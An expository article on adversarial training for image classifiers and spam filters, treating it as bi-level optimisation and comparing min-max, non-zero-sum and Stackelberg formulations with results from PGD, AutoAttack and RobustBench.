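# Adversarial training as bi-level optimisation: defending without assuming the attack's objective

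## Adversarial training and the two-level problem inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resistant to attack by attacking it during training. An attack here is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and most of the evidence about it still comes from those models.

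Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another. For each training input, an attacker searches for the change that most damages the current model, and a defender then adjusts the model to reduce that damage. In the standard version, the attacker tries to raise the same training loss that the defender tries to lower. Bi-level versions keep the nesting but let the attacker optimise something other than the defender's loss. Their proponents report more robust models and fewer training failures. It is less clear what causes these gains and whether they hold against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

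### Adversarial examples and the limits on an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it is very close to one the model gets right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave what is probably the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda". GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon", although the two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

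Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum increases the score by εmn. This can be large because an image has many pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. They used this idea to build the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step of size ε on every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

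An attacker with no limits could simply replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so any claim about robustness needs a perturbation set: the changes that the attacker may make. The most common one limits each pixel value separately. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by at most 8 of those steps. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Rescaling pixel values to run from 0 to 1, the set is

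$$\mathcal{C} = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255,$$

with the further condition that the altered image x + δ is still a valid image. The size of ε matters a great deal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could get right.

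### Classification error and cross-entropy

A classifier computes a score $z_j$ for each class j and picks the class with the highest score. Its classification error on one image is 1 if that class is wrong and 0 if it is right. The attacker ultimately wants to raise this error and the defender wants to lower it, but neither can optimise it directly with gradient methods. Small changes to the parameters or the pixels almost always leave the error unchanged and otherwise make it jump, so there is no slope to follow.

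Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. The model converts its scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the loss for an image with correct class y is

$$\ell = -\log p_y.$$

If the probability of the correct class in a two-class problem falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the classification error goes from 0 to 1, while the cross-entropy only rises from 0.67 to 0.71. Cross-entropy is a smooth surrogate for the error, so an optimiser can follow its gradient, but it measures something different. The difference is mostly harmless for a defender who lowers the loss. One of the main disputes over the standard method is whether it is also harmless for an attacker who raises the loss.

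### One round of training

Mądry and colleagues set out the form of adversarial training that later work uses as the baseline. Each round starts with a batch of labelled images and the current parameters θ, and proceeds as follows.

1. Move each image to a random starting point inside its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels, holding the parameters fixed.
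3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, so that the loss goes up.
4. If a value has left the perturbation set, return it to the nearest allowed value. Then go back to step 2, for a set number of repetitions.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the altered images with their original, correct labels, and take one gradient step on the parameters so that the loss goes down.

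Steps 1 to 4 are the attack, projected gradient descent or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; here the attack climbs.) In symbols, with step size α and with Π for the return to the perturbation set, each repetition is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big),$$

and step 5 is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, with β the learning rate.

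For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. If a pixel value of 120 starts at a random 117 and the gradient always points upwards, the first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, the highest value the budget allows, and it stays there after the seventh. Each batch needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the parameter update, compared with one in total for ordinary training. This extra computation explains much of the later interest in one-step attacks.

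Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation, training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples. The error rate of their MNIST network on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, so the benefit came from searching for harmful perturbations.

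### Measuring robustness

A defended model's standard accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The same defended network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When an attack fails on an image, a better search may still find an adversarial example, so measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the real one.

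How far off can PGD be? Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common causes of failure. One is the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others. The other is cross-entropy itself. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

and when the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, every term is close to zero. Multiply all of a model's scores by a thousand and its decisions stay exactly the same, but the computed gradient can vanish, PGD has nothing to follow, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein checked this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Its gradients were zero at almost every pixel until they divided the scores by a constant, after which ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate.

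Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the "difference of logits ratio", a loss that divides the gap between the correct score and its best rival by another gap between scores, so that rescaling cancels out. This version aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
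- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for the model of Mądry and colleagues, one that Wang and Zhang published in 2019, and one that Pang and colleagues published in 2020.

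| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The two attacks in the middle columns use the same search method and the same perturbation set, and differ mainly in the loss they maximise. Changing the loss hardly affects the result for the first model, but the third looks almost invulnerable under one attack and has no robustness at all under the other. Part of the gap could come from the second attack aiming at nine classes in turn. On Wang and Zhang's model, however, the untargeted version of that attack, with five random restarts, already brought accuracy down to 36.58%, so most of the difference there seems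 to come from the loss.

AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, ranks entries by it, though its organisers also invite attacks designed against particular defences, in case new defences adapt to AutoAttack's four fixed attacks. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair criticism of how realistic the threat is, but it matters less when comparing training methods, which requires a strict common test.

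*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models on that leaderboard at 8/255, where an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps. The models average 87.49% standard accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their standard accuracy is on average 7.59 points below that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a similar architecture. The most robust model reaches 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attack still lowers its accuracy by about 18 points.

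### The bi-level problem

The training round above alternates between two problems that together form a bi-level problem. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a problem whose upper-level objective depends on the solution of the lower level. The paper traces the idea to Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first while anticipating a follower's best response. In adversarial training, the defender leads by fixing the parameters θ, and the attacker follows by choosing δ given those parameters.

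Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, wrote this in a general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\, x + \delta^*(\theta),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}}\; \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, \delta, x, y).$$

The upper level minimises the average training loss on perturbed images. The lower level sets each image's perturbation to one that minimises the attack objective $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ over the perturbation set. The perturbation also depends on x and y, though the notation omits this.

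Now set the attack objective to minus the training loss. Minimising $-\ell_{\text{tr}}$ is the same as maximising $\ell_{\text{tr}}$, so δ\*(θ) becomes the perturbation with the highest training loss, and the training loss at δ\*(θ) is simply that maximum. Substituting it into the upper level gives

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}}\; \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big],$$

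which is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. This is the zero-sum case, where whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. Min-max training was a bi-level problem all along, so the word "bi-level" alone does not mark out the newer methods. They differ in the attack objective, or in how they solve the problem. Some, for instance, also differentiate through δ\*(θ), whose dependence on θ (the implicit gradient) the ordinary update in step 5 ignores.

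In the panda example, an attacker who wants the label "gibbon" and no other has an objective that is not the negative of the training loss. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes such a targeted attack as minimising the loss towards the target label, here $-\log p_{\text{gibbon}}$. The defender still minimises $-\log p_{\text{panda}}$. A perturbation that makes the model confidently predict "bear" greatly increases the defender's loss, as a min-max attacker wants, but doesn't give this attacker the label "gibbon". *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) separates the objectives for a different reason. Its attacker wants any misclassification at all, and maximises the negative margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, because maximising cross-entropy doesn't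 reliably cause misclassification.

When the attacker and defender have separate objectives, two perturbations can be equally good for the attacker but very different for the defender. This doesn't happen in the zero-sum case, where perturbations that are equally good for a min-max attacker give the same training loss, so it makes no difference which one the defender trains on. The usual convention, called optimistic in the literature, lets the upper level, here the defender, choose among the attacker's equally good perturbations, which amounts to assuming that attackers break ties in the defender's favour.

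### What "attack-agnostic" can mean

Authors often describe a defence as attack-agnostic, meaning that it does not rely on knowledge of the attack. The term is ambiguous because an attack has several parts, and a defender may lack knowledge of any one of them. The bi-level formula separates the attacker's objective, $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, from the type of attack, which is the perturbation set C (for example, small changes to every pixel, rotations or added fog). The formula does not include the procedure, which is the algorithm the attacker uses to search for δ\*(θ), including the number of steps and restarts and whether it uses gradients.

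A defence can fail when any one of these changes, even if the other two stay fixed. The models of Wang and Zhang and of Pang and colleagues withstood attacks with one objective but failed against another. For procedure, the clearest evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget and found no robustness to PGD, although PGD maximises the same loss over the same perturbation set. Failures caused by a change of type are harder to see in leaderboard scores, because each score covers a single perturbation set. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, measures perturbation size in three ways because a model's score under one measure can hide a failure under another.

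A method can avoid one of these assumptions and still depend on the other two. In min-max training, if the defender could solve the inner maximisation exactly, a low worst-case loss would limit the damage from every perturbation in the set, regardless of the attacker's objective or search procedure. There would still be no guarantee for images outside the set, such as rotated ones. In practice, the defender runs seven steps of PGD and hopes to come close to the maximum, which brings back the assumption about procedure.

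## The case for one shared objective

A two-line proof shows that an exact worst-case search would protect against attackers with any goal. This result is the main reason to doubt that the attacker needs an objective of its own.

### A bound for every attacker

Let a be any rule for choosing perturbations. The rule can depend on the image, the label and the model's parameters, and the attacker who uses it can want anything at all, as long as a(x) stays inside the perturbation set C. Then

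$$\ell(\theta,\, x+a(x),\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \ell(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{for every image } x,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,\, x+a(x),\, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \ell(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The first line holds because a(x) is one of the perturbations that the maximum ranges over. Averaging over images gives the second line, whose right-hand side is the quantity that min-max training minimises. If that quantity is 0.3, an attacker who wants the label "gibbon" cannot push the defender's average loss above 0.3, and neither can one who wants "bear" or one who changes pixels at random. No smaller bound holds for every attacker, because one who maximises the loss reaches 0.3.

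The maximum in the min-max formula serves as a bound, so the defender doesn't have to assume that any attacker is trying to maximise cross-entropy, even though the formula seems to describe one.

The bound also covers classification error. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives some wrong class at least as much probability as the right one. The right class therefore has a probability of at most 1/2, and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If we count the error as 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, it is at most the image's cross-entropy divided by 0.69. With an average worst-case cross-entropy of 0.2, attackers confined to the set can cause errors on at most 29% of images. If the average is above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Cross-entropy is also a poor guide for the attacker, because a high loss need not mean an error.

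A defender who uses separate objectives must specify the attacker's objective, then train on the perturbation that best serves it. The first line of the proof shows that the defender's loss on this perturbation is never higher than the worst-case loss. A bi-level method can therefore have a lower training loss than min-max on the same model, even though the model is no safer.

Min-max problems are also easier to solve than general bi-level problems. Zhang and colleagues describe them as much simpler in their tutorial on bi-level optimisation, partly because Danskin's theorem lets the defender ignore, under suitable conditions, how the best attack shifts when the parameters change. The theorem's proof doesn't rely on anything specific to images, so it applies equally to zero-sum training of language models.

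However, specifying the attacker's objective doesn't always narrow the protection. Robey and colleagues start from a zero-sum game over classification error, and choose their attacker's objective so that its exact solution is also a worst case for that error. They want the same guarantee as proponents of the min-max formulation, but object to using cross-entropy to get it. The bound is strongest as an objection to methods whose attacker has a narrower goal than causing any misclassification.

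### Choosing between two models

Suppose an attacker has only two perturbations available, and the defender has to choose between two models with these losses:

| | First perturbation | Second perturbation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Min-max training picks model A, because 0.5 is less than 0.9. A defender who believes that the attacker prefers the first perturbation picks model B. That choice lowers the defender's loss from 0.5 to 0.2 if the belief is right, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 if the belief is wrong.

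If the attacker uses the first perturbation with probability p, model B's expected loss is 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only when p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. A defender who is 80% sure of the first perturbation would do better on average with model B, whose expected loss would be 0.34.

But that calculation treats p as fixed, and in adversarial training the attacker moves second. An attacker who can inspect model B and wants to do the most damage will use the second perturbation every time, whatever earlier attackers did. Model B is a good choice only if the defender knows something about the attacker's goal that will still be true after the attacker has seen the model. The defender doesn't need that knowledge to choose model A, but model A does 0.3 worse than model B whenever the optimistic belief is correct.

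### PGD as a stand-in for every first-order attack

This argument assumes that the defender can find the perturbation that maximises the loss. But a deep network's loss can have many separate peaks within one perturbation set, and PGD may stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues recognised this problem when they proposed the min-max formulation and ran an experiment to see how much it mattered.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image, with as many as 100,000 restarts. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set would be, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that an attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss is unlikely to find a much higher loss than PGD does. They proposed PGD as a universal "first-order" adversary, meaning that a network robust to PGD should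 be robust to every attack that uses only gradients.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" draws a conclusion about all gradient methods from the behaviour of one, projected gradient descent (PGD). Agreement among 100,000 runs of PGD is good evidence that more restarts won't help much, but weaker evidence about attacks that search differently or maximise a different loss. The preprint's abstract promises a guarantee against "any adversary", while the abstract of the version published in 2018 promises one against "a well-defined class of adversaries".

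Later attacks did only modest damage to their own networks. On the MNIST network, where attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered accuracy under attack from 89.62% to 88.50%. Nearly all of that drop came from the gradient-free Square Attack, which lowered accuracy to 88.56% on its own. Both versions of Auto-PGD left it at 90.57%. The *mnist challenge*, a public contest to break the same network, lists a best result of 88.00% from August 2021. Several gradient-based entries come close, including a PGD attack that chooses its starting points differently and reached 88.13%. Years of effort by specialists therefore lowered accuracy by less than two points on the MNIST network, and AutoAttack lowered it by three points on the CIFAR-10 network.

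Other defences fared much worse. Of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested with the full ensemble, 8 lost more than 30 points. This suggests that PGD is a reasonable substitute for stronger attacks on networks trained with plain min-max PGD. It is not a safe test of defences in general, and the original claim was too broad if it meant that it was.

### When the maximum is only an estimate

PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss. If it finds a loss of 0.5 on an image where the true maximum is 0.9, the defender trains against 0.5, and the proof doesn't cover an attacker who reaches 0.9. Stronger attacks shrink this gap but can't show that it has closed. In a recent example, the model at the top of Bunzel's ranking scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench now lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, after an attack that works around a component its designers had added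 to an already trained network.

Verified training bounds the maximum from above. The defender replaces the attack with a calculation that can overestimate the worst-case loss but never underestimate it, so the bound holds for every attacker in the set, including those using search methods not yet invented. This works well on MNIST, where the model that best resisted AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests classified 93.96% of test images correctly under attack, and its designers could prove that no attack within the budget would bring it below 93.32%.

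On CIFAR-10, obtaining a proven bound means losing far more accuracy. RobustBench lists a small verified network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, almost identical to the 32.64% it keeps under AutoAttack. Its standard accuracy is only 44.73%. The network of Mądry and colleagues has no proven bound, but its standard accuracy is nearly twice as high and it keeps about 11 points more under AutoAttack. Most developers would choose the second network and so accept an estimate of robustness instead of a bound.

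Even an exact maximum on the training images wouldn't guarantee robustness on new images, which is what users want. A network can have a low worst-case loss on the images it trained on and a high one on others.

### The cost in standard accuracy

Making a model more robust can also make it less accurate on ordinary images. Robey and colleagues mention a widely held belief that robustness and accuracy may be irreconcilable, and Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues in which the conflict is inherent rather than a result of poor training.

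For example, suppose a classifier has to tell two classes apart using 10,000 faint measurements and one strong one. Each faint measurement averages +0.04 for the first class and −0.04 for the second, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One alone is almost useless, but their sum averages +400 or −400 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.997% of the time. The strong measurement is always +1 or −1 and gives the right class 90% of the time.

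Suppose an attacker can shift every measurement by up to 0.08. A full shift moves the average of each faint measurement from +0.04 to −0.04, or the reverse, so a classifier that uses their sum is wrong 99.997% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong measurement, so a classifier that uses only that one keeps its 90% accuracy. Of these two classifiers, min-max training selects the second, whose standard accuracy is about ten points lower. More training data would not change this, because the defender in this example already knows every average exactly.

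Photographs may not be like this. People recognise the panda with or without the adversarial pattern, so the features they rely on must survive it. How much adversarial training lowers accuracy on real images has to be measured.

In Bunzel's comparison with similar undefended networks, defended networks lost an average of 7.59 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 3.50 points when the budget instead limited the perturbation's Euclidean size to 0.5. The average drop was 8.52 points at 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 17.47 points, or 13.96 counting only exact matches of architecture. The drop seems to depend a great deal on the task and the perturbation set, so a single figure for the trade-off would be misleading.

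Supporters of min-max training reply that much of the lost accuracy comes from too little data or too small a network. The most useful evidence is four CIFAR-10 models from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which RobustBench lists with the following results at 8/255. In each network's name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width multiplier.

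| Network | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Extra images raised WideResNet-70-16's standard accuracy by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7. Under a strict trade-off, one would have risen at the expense of the other. Moving from the third network to the much larger fourth also raised both, but the first two networks show no comparable benefit from size without the extra images. I think a larger network helps mainly when there is enough data to make use of it.

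Synthetic images can replace real ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) added 100 million of them. With the same data, moving from a small PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 58.50% to 66.10%, but standard accuracy only from 87.35% to 88.74%. The model with the highest best-known robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.71%, used 300 million synthetic images and an even larger network. Its standard accuracy is 93.68%.

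This is close to the 94.78% of the undefended model on the same leaderboard, but that model is a much smaller network trained without those 300 million images, so the small gap doesn't show that robustness now sacrifices almost no accuracy. The best ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%, and the ten most robust models are on average 5.85 points below it. Extra data and size have certainly made robust models more accurate, but it is harder to tell how much more accurate a model with the same resources would be without robust training.

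Evidence from other kinds of attack suggests that model size matters more than the amount of training data. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with masks, image corruptions, random perturbations and other attacks that need no access to gradients. Ten times more training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The result is only loosely relevant to min-max training because these attacks don't search for the worst perturbation in a set. It also concerns robustness, not standard accuracy.

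Which data the defender adds may also matter. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which some examples are "hard" because the signal separating their classes is smaller than the attacker's budget, like the faint measurements above. As adversarial training includes more hard examples, standard accuracy on hard test examples rises but robust accuracy on them falls. On test examples whose signal is larger than the budget, both kinds of accuracy fall. At least in this model, adding hard examples makes the trade-off worse.

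## The case for modelling what the attacker wants

Spammers and fraudsters attack filters to make money, and any harm to the filter's accuracy is a side effect. Min-max training instead assumes an attacker whose only aim is to raise the defender's loss. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected that this assumption is often too pessimistic. A fraudster with stolen account details wants to maximise profit, while an email provider wants to catch nearly all spam and block almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict, but neither is the exact negative of the other. A filter built for the worst case may therefore guard against changes that no spammer would bother to make, and catch less real spam.

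### A filter that moves first

Brückner and Scheffer modelled spam filtering as a Stackelberg game in which the provider commits to a filter and the senders then rewrite their emails in response. An earlier model, in which both sides choose at the same time, offers no guarantee if spammers can probe the filter before they write.

The filter turns each email into a vector x of features, such as which words it contains, and gives it a score w·x. A positive score means spam. The defender chooses the weights w, and the senders replace each email $x_i$ with an altered version $x_i'$. With every email counting equally, as in the experiments, the defender minimises

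$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_{d}(w \cdot x_i',\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_{d}}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

and the senders minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_{a}(w \cdot x_i',\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_{a}}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i' - x_i\|^2.$$

The defender's loss penalises misclassified emails, and its second term discourages large weights. The senders' loss usually penalises high scores, because the filter blocks emails that score highly. Its second term penalises rewriting. This penalty grows with the square of the distance an email moves, and ρₐ sets its weight. For simplicity, the model treats all senders, including honest ones, as a single player.

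Suppose the senders' loss is the score. Their best reply is to move every email by −w/ρₐ, where ρₐ sets the penalty for changing an email. This lowers each score by ‖w‖²/ρₐ. If a filter gives the word "free" a weight of 0.6 and "meeting" a weight of −0.8, and ρₐ is 4, the senders reduce the "free" feature by 0.15 and raise the "meeting" feature by 0.2. The score falls by 0.25. If ρₐ were 1, it would fall by 1. When ρₐ is very large, the senders hardly change their emails, and the defender is back to ordinary training.

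This loss gives legitimate senders as much reason to rewrite their emails as it gives spammers. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^score), is more realistic because it flattens out at low scores, so a sender whose email already gets through has little to gain by changing it. With the penalty for changes, ρₐ, set to 4, the simulated senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam email, but only 3 per legitimate one. With ρₐ at 1,024, they changed fewer than 2 words per spam email.

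With either loss, the senders have exactly one best reply in the feature space, because the loss is convex and the rewriting cost is strictly convex. The defender can substitute the condition that defines that reply into the upper level and solve a single problem with standard software, though the software may find only a local optimum. Bi-level problems in general are NP-hard, even when every objective and constraint is linear.

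### How the filters did on later spam

Brückner and Scheffer tested the idea on four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, tested it on all the later ones, and repeated this 20 times. They divided each collection's later emails into 20 consecutive periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. They compared the methods by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked emails that are spam. The table shows how often each method in the left-hand column was significantly better, and how often significantly worse, than the method at the top.

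| | Ordinary support vector machine | Ordinary logistic regression | Worst-case Stackelberg game | Support vector machine for invariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game, logistic loss | 69 : 6 | 57 : 5 | 48 : 9 | 30 : 18 |
| Stackelberg game, linear loss | 54 : 6 | 48 : 6 | 46 : 17 | 23 : 20 |
| Simultaneous game | 72 : 0 | 72 : 0 | 57 : 2 | 40 : 6 |

In the worst-case game, the senders' loss is the negative of the defender's. The logistic game beat the worst-case game 48 times and lost to it 9 times, which supports the view that assuming the senders are purely opposed to the defender is too pessimistic.

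The results in the last column weaken that conclusion. The support vector machine for invariances is also a worst-case method, but its attacker rescales features instead of being penalised for distance. It lost to the logistic game by only 30 to 18 and beat the worst-case game by 39 to 10. Changing what a worst-case attacker can do therefore made almost as much difference as changing what the attacker wants. The worst-case game is also harder to optimise because the senders' problem is no longer convex, which may explain some of its poor results.

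The test emails also came from spammers who had never seen these filters, so they show how spam changed over the years in response to the filters then in use, but not how spammers would have responded to the new ones. On a collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed about equally well. The experiment also gives little support for having the filter move first, since the logistic Stackelberg game beat the simultaneous game 16 times and lost 14 times.

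### When several replies are equally good

With separate objectives, the defender has to assume something about which of several equally good replies the attacker will pick. Let F be the defender's loss, f the attack objective, and S(θ) the set of perturbations that minimise f for a model with parameters θ. The defender can solve either of these problems:

$$\text{optimistic: } \min_{\theta}\, \min_{\delta \in S(\theta)} F(\theta, \delta), \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \min_{\theta}\, \max_{\delta \in S(\theta)} F(\theta, \delta).$$

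The optimistic form assumes that the attacker picks the best reply that is least harmful to the defender, and the pessimistic form assumes the most harmful one. In a zero-sum game f = −F, so all the perturbations in S(θ) give the same F and the two forms are identical.

Optimistic and pessimistic defenders can make different choices when the attacker's objective is separate from their own. Suppose that under filter A a spammer earns the same from short texts as from large images, but the email provider loses 1 from texts and 5 from images, which take up more storage. Under filter B, texts earn the spammer more than images, and the provider loses 3. An optimistic provider expects the spammer to send texts under filter A, so it expects to lose 1 and chooses that filter. A pessimistic provider expects images and a loss of 5, so it chooses filter B.

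The pessimistic form seems safer because an indifferent spammer has no reason to spare the provider, but it only protects against exact ties. If images earned the spammer 1% less than texts under filter A, the provider would expect texts and choose filter A under both forms. A small error in estimating the spammer's profits could then raise the provider's loss from 1 to 5, the same kind of risk as choosing model B in the earlier two-model example. Brückner and Scheffer wrote their game in the pessimistic form, but this makes no difference to the versions with a unique best reply.

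### Dropping convexity and uniqueness

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that allows for several equally good attacks and does not need the attacker's objective to be convex. The attacker generates new emails by setting how often each of 1,000 common words appears. Each word has two settings, one for its frequency and one that smooths the choice between including and omitting it, so that the solver can use derivatives.

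Write v for all these settings, $G_i(v)$ for the i-th generated email, and ℓ for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes. In the spam experiment, leaving aside a term that discourages large weights, the defender minimises

$$F(w,v) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^m \ell(w, G_i(v), \text{spam}),$$

and the attacker minimises

$$f(w,v) = \sum_{i=1}^m \ell(w, G_i(v), \text{legitimate}).$$

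The attacker uses the defender's loss with the label reversed. Unlike the senders in the 2011 model, it incurs no penalty for changing its data.

The solution method starts by describing the best replies as all settings v for which f(w, v) is no greater than its minimum value. This is true whatever the shape of f and however many best replies there are. From it, Benfield and colleagues derived conditions that a solution should satisfy:

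$$\nabla_w F = 0, \qquad \nabla_v F - \lambda \nabla_v f = 0, \qquad \nabla_v f = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

At a point that satisfies these conditions, no small change to the weights improves the filter to first order, and no small change to the settings improves the attack. The condition with λ comes from choosing the one that is worst for the filter from among the attacker's best replies. For 1,000 words, there are 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm searches for an approximate solution by repeatedly replacing the equations with linear approximations and taking a damped least-squares step. The derivation still assumes that the best replies change in a well-behaved way as the filter changes, and a point that satisfies the conditions need not be the best filter.

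The experiments used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. In each case, the filter trained on the earliest 2,000 texts and was tested on later years. The performance measure was the P4 score, which is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. The scores appear only in plots, so the comparisons here cover which method did better, but not by how much.

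On emails up to 2001, the new filter generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression. From 2003 onwards, it beat the 2011 model every year for at least one of the seven amounts of generated spam tested. On reviews, the 2011 model did better from 2004 to 2006. From 2007, the new filter matched or beat it every year for at least one amount, and for all seven from 2012 to 2014. Its designers expected it to lose some accuracy on early data in return for better results later. But requiring success for only one of the seven amounts favours the new filter, because a defender has to choose the amount before seeing the later data.

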